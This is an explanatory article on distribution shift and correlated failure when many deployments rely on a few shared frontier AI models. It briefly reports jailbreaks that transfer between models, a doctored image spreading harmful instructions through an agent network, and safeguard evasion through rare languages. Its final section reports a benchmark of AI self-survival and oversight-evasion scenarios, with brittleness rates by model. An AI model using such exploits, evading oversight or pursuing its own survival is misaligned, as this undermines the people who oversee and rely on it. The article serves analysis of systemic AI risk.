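# Distribution shift and correlated failure in widely deployed frontier AI models

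## What is distribution shift, and why does it matter more when one model is used everywhere?

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a machine-learning model was trained and the conditions in which people use it. A model learns patterns from examples drawn from particular sources, such as certain hospitals, certain years, or certain parts of the internet. The training distribution is the overall pattern of those examples, meaning which inputs appear, how often, and with which correct outputs. When inputs start to follow a different pattern, or the correct output for a familiar input changes, the model can start making errors even though the model itself has not changed.

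Distribution shift is an old engineering problem for single systems. If one hospital's diagnostic software misreads images from a new scanner, the errors affect only that hospital. The problem matters more when hospitals, vehicle makers, software firms and governments all rely on the same few models, because one change could cause the same mistake in all of them. Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than independent failures would. Sharing a model makes them possible, but something also has to change many users' inputs at about the same time.

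### Kinds of shift

If x is an input and y is the correct output, the training distribution is a joint probability P(x, y). *Shift Happens* (2021) defines shift as any change in this distribution between the old data and the new. The joint probability can be factored as P(x) times P(y|x) or as P(y) times P(x|y), and statisticians classify shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings might be used in a noisy kitchen. The sounds are new, but the correct transcript of each recording has not changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes this problem in speech systems that some of the team had trained. The systems' accuracy on noisy speech was very poor, and they were often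 highly confident in their errors.

Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how common each outcome is, P(y), while the outcomes themselves look the same as before. Suppose a model estimates from symptoms whether a patient has flu. In the data used to build it, 5% of patients had flu, and fever with a cough was ten times as likely in someone with flu as in someone without. Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting odds, 5 to 95, by ten, so the model learns to give a patient with these symptoms about a 34% chance of flu. In an epidemic where 30% of patients have flu, the correct figure is about 81%, so a clinic relying on the model would send too many sick people home. Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct the estimate by putting that rate into the formula in place of the old one.

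Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and correct output. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, after which an applicant with the same income and history no longer poses the same risk. Concept shift and covariate shift can be hard to separate in practice. The paper's example of covariate shift is rising wages that slowly make an income-based credit score fail, but if a given salary no longer indicates the same risk, the relation has changed as well as the inputs.

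The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Under covariate shift, a developer can reweight the training examples, counting each in proportion to how much more common it is in use than in training. Amodei and colleagues point out that this method breaks down when the two distributions differ greatly, because a few rare examples then carry almost all the weight. They also call its underlying assumption untestable, since testing it requires correct answers from the new setting, which are usually unavailable. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) adds that, in the setting it studies, data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. An operator who sees unusual inputs may therefore be unable to tell which correction to apply. Concept shift is even harder to correct, because the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed in an unknown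 way, and reweighting old examples only reproduces the old answers.

With a large language model, x is everything the model is given (the question, attached documents, web search results) and y is any acceptable response. The training distribution is a huge body of text that developers mostly don't disclose, so outsiders can rarely say precisely which inputs are out-of-distribution, that is, unlike the inputs common in the training data. Some cases are clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), notes that people can sometimes get round a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in its training data.

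### A few models under many products

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means it can do many kinds of tasks. The 2026 safety report estimates that building one costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and salaries. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027.

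Once a frontier model is trained, answering one more question costs very little. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) explains that the average cost per user falls as customers join, and that what customers type supplies data for training the next model, so the leaders' advantage is self-reinforcing. Most organisations rent access to a frontier model instead of training one, and add their own instructions, documents and software. Each such use is a deployment, and a single model may have millions. When many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models built from the same components, they form a monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with one crop.

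At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week when the 2026 report appeared in February. According to the same report, a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underlie applications in health care, finance, education and other fields. The weekly figure doesn't show how users are divided among models. Concentration has been measured directly in cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google together provide 67% of the world's services, according to the 2025 report. But cloud share matters mainly for outages, because two different models in the same data centre would both go offline if it failed but would not necessarily make the same errors.

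However, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Lewis Hammond and colleagues of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, notes in a footnote that newcomers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently produced cheaper models that matched the state of the art. If that continues, the argument from cost weakens, though models from a larger number of suppliers could still share a great deal of training data.

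### Four ways to fail together

Many deployments of one model can fail at the same time for quite different reasons, and the phrase "single point of failure" covers all of them.

If the service goes down, every product that depends on it stops. Everyone notices, so the fallback (the people, procedures or simpler systems that take over when a model is unavailable or unreliable) can start at once.

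The developer can ship a bad update, in which case the model changes while the world stays the same. Hammond and colleagues imagine an update that inadvertently connects or disconnects a vast number of applications and agents (AI systems that take actions with tools over many steps). Once someone traces the problem to the update, the developer can go back to the previous version.

An attacker can find one exploit and reuse it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by Usman Anwar and colleagues, cites several studies in which the same jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat a model's safeguards, worked on different language models. Hammond's survey describes a 2024 result in which a single doctored image, introduced into a network of up to a million agents, spread harmful instructions from agent to agent through their routine exchanges. The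 number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. An attacker's inputs are unusual, so they might strictly count as distribution shift too. We treat them separately because an adversary chooses them to cause failure, and defenders can hunt for the adversary and block the exploit.

Deployments can also fail together because the world changes, even when the service is running, the developer has altered nothing and nobody is attacking. A new disease, a new law or the outbreak of a war changes what thousands of deployments receive, or what the right response would be, within the same few days. Such an event is a shared shock, and this last route to joint failure is the one that the term distribution shift properly describes. The model keeps producing output that looks normal, as the speech recogniser did when it made confident errors, but on a larger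 scale. Reverting to an earlier version of the model does not help, because that version learned from the same conditions, which no longer hold.

The usual reference case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. It resulted partly from unusual conditions and partly from interaction between algorithms. Testimony from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes a market already down about 1.5% by 2 p.m. amid worries about Greece and a British election. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began an automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, which produced the largest one-day change in any trader's position that year. According to the regulators' joint report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's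 trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders began buying the contracts and reselling them to one another, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Such trading adds volume without adding real buyers, and a program that sells in proportion to volume then sells faster. By 2:45:28 outstanding buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied. Using records of individual trades, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed prices in the same way as on the three days before. This resembles distribution shift, because their pattern of trading stayed the same while the market changed. But the traders ran separate programs with no common model, so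 the crash is better evidence about feedback between algorithms than about monoculture.

### How the concern took shape

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, made distribution shift a standard topic in AI safety. Every example in its discussion of shift concerns one system, and the discussion does not cover the same system deployed in many places. In one example, a cleaning robot that learned its job on factory floors uses harsh chemicals in an office, or tries to wash the office pets with soap. In another, a program that manages electricity mistakenly but confidently concludes that a region is short of power and overloads the grid. Safety checks that depend on a trained model can also fail silently on unfamiliar data. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system under shift to perform well often and to recognise when it is performing badly, so that it can act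 cautiously or ask a person, though they conceded that there may be no time to ask.

Because large-scale training is so expensive, many deployed systems share similar or identical learned components. Anwar and colleagues argued in 2024, under the name "foundationality", that this sharing could leave systems open to correlated failures in both safety and ability. They added that similar agents may also find it easier to cooperate. Their evidence for correlated failures was that jailbreaks transfer between models, which concerns failures caused by attackers and is little evidence about failures caused by changes in the world. They left open whether giving each copy a different "personality" or set of ethical principles would make the copies diverse enough, or whether that would take further training.

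In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described the AI economy as a network in which a few models have far more connections than anything else, so the agents built on them inherit the same failure modes, security holes and biases. Overlapping training data, and training models on the output of other models, could make this worse. They discuss distribution shift separately, and name other agents as a source of it that the 2016 paper had not considered. A negotiating agent that trained against too narrow a range of opponents may be badly overconfident against new ones, and those opponents keep adapting. The survey comes closest to connecting the two ideas in a footnote on the Flash Crash. Trouble can arise when many agents follow similar strategies and respond to the same signal, and they suggest that this could become much worse if a handful of frontier models made the decisions for a vast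 number of seemingly different agents.

The survey does not test this argument. Its one experiment on networks measured how errors grow as they pass down a chain, not whether many systems err at once from a common cause. The language model GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles repeatedly, and the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

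The International AI Safety Reports have treated market concentration and single points of failure differently from one edition to the next. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gave them their own section, and the full report of January 2025 kept the topic among the systemic risks. In the full report, Bengio defined a single point of failure as a part whose failure disrupts the whole system, and warned that flaws, vulnerabilities, bugs or biases in a dominant model could cause simultaneous failures across several industries. His example was a security flaw that exposes banks and government agencies at the same time. The list does not include changed conditions, although brittleness under shift could count as a flaw. The report also states that no established method existed for modelling the effects of such a failure.

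By February 2026, the report no longer had a separate section on single points of failure. Its chapter on systemic risks now covers jobs and human autonomy, and single points of failure get only a short passage in a section on why AI risks are hard to manage. This is probably largely because the editors had narrowed the report's scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Nothing in the passage suggests that they thought the danger had decreased. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (August 2026) still cites the report and Hammond's survey as listing correlated failure among agents on the same base model as a known concern.

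The shorter passage by Bengio and colleagues adds an idea that the old section didn't include: model convergence, the observation that systems from separate developers "seem to process information in similar ways". An organisation that buys from two suppliers in case one system fails could then find that both make the same mistake. The passage gives no figure for how often that would happen.

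## How does sharing a model turn separate errors into one large failure?

Copies of a model can fail independently of one another if their inputs are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use one model to read scans, and the model misreads 1% of scans like those in its training data. If each hospital submits one such scan, from a different patient, an error at one hospital does not make an error at another more likely. The number of errors would average ten, with a standard deviation of about three, and would exceed 30 less than once in a million trials. A thousand different models with the same error rate would produce the same distribution of totals.

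A shared model turns separate errors into one large failure only if many copies receive the same input or something changes the error rate of all the copies at once. Warnings about monoculture often omit this condition.

### Error rates that depend on the state of the world

Let S be the state of the world, for example "ordinary winter" or "new epidemic", and let q(S) be the model's error rate in that state. Within a given state, deployments with separate inputs still fail independently. But nobody knows in advance which state will occur, so a failure in one deployment is evidence of a bad state, in which other deployments are likely to fail too.

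Write F₁ = 1 if the first deployment fails and 0 if it does not, and define F₂ in the same way for the second. A standard identity, the law of total covariance, splits the covariance of F₁ and F₂ into the average covariance within a state and the covariance of their expected values across states. The first part is zero. Both expected values equal q(S), so the second part is the covariance of q(S) with itself, which is its variance:

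Cov(F₁, F₂) = 0 + Var(q(S))

If the error rate is the same in every state, its variance is zero and the failures are independent. Even an event that changes everyone's inputs creates no correlation if the error rate stays at 1%.

This mathematics predates concerns about AI. *Estimators for the binomial failure rate common cause model* describes Vesely's model of a system whose components are exposed to random shocks. Each shock gives every component the same chance of failing, and components can also fail individually between shocks. Lenders use a similar model for borrowers who may default in the same recession. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) sets out a version in which defaults are independent once the common default rate is fixed, and all the correlation comes from not knowing that rate.

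Real deployments differ in their users, instructions and documents, so a shock may not affect them equally. The covariance is then between two different error rates, q₁(S) and q₂(S), and could be close to zero, or even negative if the shock makes one hospital's cases harder and another's easier. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) shows that no two defaults are negatively correlated if every borrower's chance of default rises with the common factor. The same holds for errors in different deployments if a worse shock raises every error rate.

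The variance of the total number of failures, K, is

Var(K) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

where N is the number of deployments, p is the chance that any one of them fails, averaged over the possible states, and r is the correlation between the failures of any two, equal to Var(q(S)) divided by p(1 − p). The part before the square bracket is the variance that independent failures would have. Because the formula multiplies r by N − 1, a correlation too small to notice between two deployments can dominate the total. With r = 0.01, the variance is about 11 times the independent figure for 1,000 deployments and about 10,000 times for a million.

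### One model or ten

Suppose a shock reaches the 1,000 hospitals, such as a new virus that changes how lungs look on a scan. Each hospital has one case. The shock has a 10% chance of raising any given model's error rate from 1% to 50%. Either all the hospitals share one model, or ten models with independent weaknesses serve 100 hospitals each.

Each hospital has a 5.9% chance of an error under both arrangements (10% × 50% + 90% × 1%). The expected number of failures is therefore 59 in both cases, but the arrangements differ in most other ways.

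| | One shared model | Ten models, 100 hospitals each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 59 | 59 |
| Standard deviation of failures | about 147 | about 47 |
| Chance that some model breaks | 10% | about 65% |
| Chance that at least half the hospitals have a broken model | 10% | about 0.16% |

With one model, there are about 10 failures nine times in ten and about 500 one time in ten, so the actual number is almost never close to the expected 59. With ten models, each break adds about 49 failures to the usual 10. There is a 35% chance that no model breaks, a 39% chance that one does, a 19% chance that two do, and a 7% chance that three or more do. All the hospitals would have a broken model only if all ten models broke, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

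The better arrangement depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If each failure does the same damage regardless of the others, the two are equally good on average. If neighbouring hospitals can absorb 100 errors but 500 would overwhelm them, ten models are much safer. People who argue for diversity usually have this case in mind. But if one broken model could cause the whole disaster, for instance by releasing something that spreads, diversity makes things worse, because the chance that at least one model breaks rises from 10% to 65%.

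Two assumptions favour the ten models. The first is that each is as reliable as the shared model, although a single model that received all the money and testing might well be harder to break. Its chance of breaking would still have to fall from 10% to about 0.16% to match the ten models' chance of affecting at least half the hospitals. The second assumption is that the ten models have independent weaknesses. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the shock breaks all ten at once, and that otherwise each breaks separately, with the probabilities set so that any given model still has a 10% chance of breaking. The chance that at least half the hospitals have a broken model is then about 5%, some thirty times the figure for independent weaknesses. How much weakness models from different developers share has to be measured.

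*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that several vendors may build on the same foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that other firms adapt to their own tasks. Buying from all of these vendors does not diversify the risk in the part they share. For instance, a language model might read a threat of legal action as a lawsuit already filed, and several insurers would then make the same mistake in their reserves. The paper also notes that one fix benefits every insurer that adopts the corrected version.

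### A risk that more deployments cannot dilute

The more separate houses an insurer covers, the closer its yearly losses per house come to the expected figure. In the hospital example, adding more hospitals doesn't make the failure rate more predictable in this way, because they all share one model. There is still a 10% chance that about half of them fail, no matter how many join.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a general version of this for AI agents built on one foundation model. They treat each agent's harm as the sum of a part that is independent of the other agents and a common shock that occurs with some small probability. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst few per cent of cases.

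In one worked example, a common shock has a 3% chance of occurring and does one unit of harm per agent, while private harm averages 0.15 per agent. Expected harm per agent is therefore 0.18. As the number of agents grows, average private harm approaches 0.15, and the shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases. Average harm per agent in those worst cases is then 3/5 × 1.15 plus 2/5 × 0.15, or 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without a common shock, average harm in the worst 5% of cases falls towards the expected harm as agents are added.

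The theorem shows that increasing the fleet's size cannot remove this floor. It gives no reason to think the floor is high in practice, because the size and probability of the shock are inputs to the theorem's mathematical model, and Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative. The floor comes from the shared exposure, so dividing the fleet among models with independent weaknesses would lower it, as it did for the hospitals.

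### Different models given the same input

So far each deployment has had its own input, but often many systems receive the same one, as when several companies screen the same job applicant or several governments read the same satellite image. Identical copies of a model will then usually give the same answer, right or wrong, because their answers can differ only through randomness in how the model generates its output. Using different models helps, but less than one might expect.

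Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out why for NASA. Engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. If versions failed independently, five mediocre programs could make one extremely reliable system. Eckhardt and Lee defined θ(x) as the share of all the programs that a population of programmers might write that would fail on input x. It measures how difficult x is. If two versions come from that population at random and receive the same random input, then

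P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts, and the second is the variance of difficulty across inputs. The second term is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers never talk to each other or copy each other's mistakes. Independence requires θ to be the same for essentially every input, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

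They illustrated the point with two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if the coins were independent. The formula is the same as the earlier one, with "state of the world" changed to "input".

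The gap in that example is tiny, but it can be very large for reliable software, because nearly all the failures occur on a few hard inputs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a distribution in which no version fails on about 99% of inputs and at most a tenth of versions fail on any of the rest. A single version then fails about twice in 10,000 inputs, and two versions fail together roughly 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A vote among five versions cuts failures by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 under independence. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

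Voting still helps in that case. It stops helping on any input that more than half of the population gets wrong, because adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. In one of their examples, 60% of versions fail on a small set of inputs and none fails elsewhere. The voting system then does worse than a single version.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model from versions chosen at random from one population to versions built by teams that deliberately use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance between the two methods' difficulty functions, which can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. In theory, such versions would fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

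Language models trained on much of the same public text look more like draws from one population. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the model to software that one AI system writes and another checks. A flaw escapes if the first system makes it and the second misses it, so the escape rate is the product of the two average rates plus the covariance of the two rates. Ghanem argues that buying the checker from another vendor does not reduce the overlap in public training data, while a conventional program analyser or a mathematical proof can catch errors of the kinds it covers even when both AI systems miss them. He proposes measuring the problem by comparing how often the checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. He treats the claim that AI builders, defenders and testers from one source all fail together as a hypothesis that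 nobody has yet measured directly. In a 2026 experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, coding agents did fail together far more often than chance would predict, though a vote among three of their programs still cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds.

A shared shock can combine both mechanisms. An epidemic changes every hospital's inputs and may move them towards cases that are difficult for every available model. Different models would then have high error rates at the same time, even though each hospital had its own patients and model supplier.

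### Losing without a shock

Monoculture can also do harm in ordinary conditions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

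If two firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. A good candidate whom the algorithm wrongly placed near the bottom has no chance with either firm. A separate human ranking would have given that candidate another chance. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm such that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better on average if both kept their human evaluators.

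The theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on the same list. This makes an independent ranking worth having.
- The firm that hires second does better when the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate rival more often leaves a good candidate behind.

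The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well using it or relying on people. By the second condition, a firm relying on people does worse when its rival uses the algorithm than when its rival also relies on people. Both firms therefore do worse when both use the algorithm than when both rely on people. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, a firm whose rival uses it will prefer to use it too, but most of the loss remains. Each firm ignores the harm its own switch does to its rival. Braess's paradox is a similar result about traffic, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

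The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked examples are small. In one with three candidates, total welfare (the summed value of the people hired) is about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with people. Under one standard model of ranking errors, monoculture has no effect. Under another, with 15 candidates, the second firm is better off sharing its rival's ranking than using an equally accurate independent one. But Kleinberg and Raghavan also constructed cases in which the shared algorithm turns total welfare from positive to negative, so their general model sets no limit on the proportional loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) later found a tight bound on the loss for a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does "not pose a grave risk to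 the overall welfare".

This mechanism depends on competition for the same people or goods. Hospitals reading their own patients' scans are not competing for either, so the theorem does not apply to them. It might apply if hospitals used one model to decide which scarce supplies to buy during an epidemic. The theorem shows that a firm's sensible decision to adopt the best available model can leave firms as a whole worse off, even if nothing visibly breaks.

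### Does sharing parts make outcomes more alike?

Kleinberg and Raghavan count the cost to firms. The applicant whom every firm rejects bears a different one. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it a systemic failure when one person gets a bad outcome from every decision-maker, and they proposed a measure of how much more often this happens than chance would predict:

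H = (observed rate of systemic failure) / (product of the separate failure rates)

If two models each fail 10% of people, both would fail 1% of people if their failures were independent. If the observed rate is 3%, H is 3. For two models, H is 1 plus the covariance of their failures divided by the product of their failure rates, which expresses Eckhardt and Lee's excess as a ratio. For the two coins, H would be 1.04. Dividing by the expected rate keeps the people whom every system fails visible even when accuracy is high, but a high H can therefore describe very few people. If two models each fail one person in 1,000, an H of 50 means that both fail 50 people in a million.

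Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether systems that share components fail the same people more often. In their first experiments, which varied the training data, they used German credit records and US census survey data to train separate models for related tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job and whether the same person has health insurance. They compared models that all learned from the same people's records with models that each had their own sample from the same population. Sharing the records generally raised H but left average error rates almost identical, so a check on accuracy alone would have missed the difference. In some settings, though, separate samples gave an equal or higher H, and the two conditions converged as the samples grew.

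Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. For images, Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, a foundation model for images and text, and others learned only from the celebrity photographs. The team expected the systems built on CLIP to fail the same people more often, but found the opposite. They suggested that CLIP's much broader training had kept those systems from picking up the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while the systems trained from scratch had all learned the same ones.

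Among the systems that did use a foundation model, H depended on how the developer adapted it. A developer can leave the model unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output, or can adjust the whole model. Leaving it unchanged gave a higher H for both images and text. But the proportion of shared parameters did not explain the results well. For text, a method that left 99.92% of the foundation model's parameters unchanged gave about the same H as one that changed all of them.

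These experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards, and the systems in each group did different tasks, so they did not test many organisations using one frontier model for the same job. They also measured errors under ordinary conditions, with no shock. Still, the image result counts against the simple argument that more sharing means more correlated failure. A broadly trained shared model may have fewer peculiar weaknesses than several narrow ones that all learned from the same limited data. In the hospital example, sharing a model means that one break affects more hospitals, but it may also make a break less likely.

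### From failures to harm

All these formulas count failures. The resulting harm depends on coupling (how far a failure in one place causes failures elsewhere) and on the available fallback, neither of which the formulas include.

Nagaraj and Lee treat coupling between agents as infection. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, an outbreak stays small however large the fleet is. If the average is above one, the outbreak can spread through much of the fleet. At an average of two, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of agents. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups cuts that to about 20%, provided the outbreak starts in only one group. A shared shock removes that protection because it can start outbreaks in every group at once.

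Coupling between agents can also correlate their errors when they don't share a model. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that all run on different models but copy one another more when conditions are bad. In their example, the average harm in the worst 5% of cases is 0.29, compared with an expected harm of 0.17, and adding agents does not close the gap. This resembles the Flash Crash, in which traders with separate programs reacted to one another's trades. The result depends on agents deferring to each other more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They cite an experiment in which language models followed the crowd less often than finance professionals had, but it did not test behaviour under stress.

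When a model fails, a good fallback can limit the result to a delay, but fallbacks have limited capacity, and the shock that breaks the model may reduce that capacity too. Nagaraj and Lee represent this by subtracting the harm that controls can contain from the harm that agents could do, with weights that change with conditions. In their example, the controls have a margin of 1.2 units in normal times. Under stress, the potential harm grows and the controls work less well, leaving a shortfall of 1.6 units, although nobody has changed the agents or the controls. Similarly, an epidemic could break the model that reads a hospital's scans in the same weeks that radiologists have the least time to read the scans themselves.

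## How much do inputs drift, and how do current models behave when they do?

The hospital example assumed, for illustration, that a shock raised a model's error rate from 1% to 50%. Actual error rates depend on how much inputs drift and how well models perform when they do. Researchers have measured both, mostly with small models or artificial scenarios.

### Same test score, different weaknesses

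In 2021, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released *WILDS*, a set of ten tests built from shifts that occur in practice, such as a new hospital, a different country or a later year. In one test, a model detects tumour tissue in microscope images. A standard model classified about 93% of images correctly when they came from the hospitals that supplied its training data, and about 70% when they came from a new hospital.

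A year earlier, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues had explained why ordinary testing can miss such weaknesses. Many settings of a model's parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) usually fit the training data equally well, and chance details such as the random starting values determine which one training produces. D'Amour's team trained the same image classifier repeatedly, changing only these details. The resulting models scored almost identically on ordinary test images, but their scores differed more on distorted ones. The scores of models that screen retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease also diverged when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

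This matters for monoculture because every deployment of one model has the same parameters. If chance variation in training left that model weak on images from a new camera, every clinic using it has the same weakness. Among a thousand separately trained models, some would perform well on the new camera. But if those models differed only by chance, a gap in their training data would weaken all of them. The experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier models, and repeating them at the frontier would be too expensive to be practical.

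### How users' prompts change

For language models, the relevant drift is in what people type. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured it with WildChat, a collection of real conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The people in it had free access to OpenAI's models and in return let researchers use what they typed. Seegmiller and Preum kept about 479,000 English conversations and divided the opening prompts in three ways:

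- by time, into 12 equal batches that they call months
- by user group, into eight groups according to how early people first appeared and how often they wrote
- by place, into nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

Training a model on one batch and testing it on another gave 192 combinations, called settings: 64 for time, 56 for user group and 72 for place.

The MAUVE score measures how different two batches of text are by comparing how often similar kinds of text occur in each. A score near 1 means the batches are nearly indistinguishable. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. The average was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 between periods and only 0.05 between places. Prompts moved further from the training data as the time gap grew. In a small sample read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer and to give more detailed instructions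 about format. Some of the difference between places may be due to language, since one of the published examples from Paris is in French despite the English filter.

Seegmiller and Preum then tested whether drift made answers worse. They fine-tuned three existing models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) on each of 27 training sets, which produced 81 models. In every setting, they compared a model with one trained on the same kind of prompts as the test. Both answered 100 prompts, and another model, GPT-4o, chose the better answer or declared a tie.

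| Type of shift | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate of 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the model lost. The paper's abstract describes this as "large performance drops (73% average loss)", which is easy to misread as a 73% fall in accuracy. A losing answer can still be a good one. Two equally good models would each win about half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. By that standard, the penalty for being out of date was modest, with 44% lost and 37% won, though it tended to grow with the time gap.

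Losses are much larger across user groups and places than across time, and the amount of drift does not explain the difference. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high. The study design may explain part of the difference. In the time comparisons, the rival model's training data covered the test month and all the earlier months, so the two models had learned from much the same material. In the other comparisons, their training data came from separate groups or places. Better data in one place can't explain the larger losses, because each place served in turn as the source of training data and as the test.

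These results are weak evidence about frontier models. The three base models had 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and each fine-tuning set held only 5,000 or 10,000 examples, whereas a frontier developer can draw on far more varied prompts. The findings apply best to a small model, such as a customer-service assistant, whose narrow group of users suddenly changes. The largest model did no better than the others, but the range of sizes is too narrow to show the effect of scale. A year of gradual change in users' habits also differs from a shared shock because it leaves the developer time to retrain.

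### Shift that deployment causes

Models themselves cause some of the drift. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that prompts grew more elaborate as people learned what the models could do. Juan Perdomo and colleagues had formalized this kind of feedback in 2020 in *Performative Prediction*, where D(θ) is the distribution of data once people have responded to a model with parameters θ. Ordinary training treats the distribution as fixed. But if a lender's model scores applicants higher for holding several credit cards, applicants will open more cards, and the number of cards will no longer indicate what it did before.

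Retraining on the new data is the obvious remedy, but it changes people's behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for a well-behaved class of training problems, repeated retraining converges if D(θ) responds weakly enough to changes in θ. If the response is too strong, retraining may never converge. A model used by one small lender will barely change how the public behaves, but the same model used by every lender could change it a great deal, and the change would affect all of those lenders at once. This lending example is an inference from the theory, and Perdomo and colleagues did not test the theory on shared language models.

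A model's output can also end up in the training data of later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on text generated by the previous one. Rare patterns disappeared first, and these matter most when conditions become unusual. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that keeping the original data and adding generated text to it prevented the collapse. Both teams used small models, so neither result shows how much frontier models have lost this way.

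### When a new fact reverses the safe choice

An action that is safe in normal conditions can do harm in an emergency. Suppose an AI system detects a process making heavy use of a company's file server during a scheduled backup. Waiting for an engineer is the cautious choice. If monitoring then shows that the process is encrypting the company's files, waiting lets the damage spread, and the system should stop the process.

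Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested twelve models on reversals of this kind. They define brittle safety as choosing the safe action in the original scenario and keeping to it after a factual update has made it harmful. The brittleness rate is the share of a model's initially safe choices that it keeps after the update. They used 351 multiple-choice scenarios about an AI system's own survival, conflicts over scarce resources, and evasion of oversight. For comparison, they wrote similar updates for 200 commonsense questions. The four proprietary models were at or near the frontier in spring 2026, but newer ones have since overtaken them.

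| Model | Brittleness, safety scenarios | Brittleness, commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Average of all twelve models | 32.4% | 15.1% |

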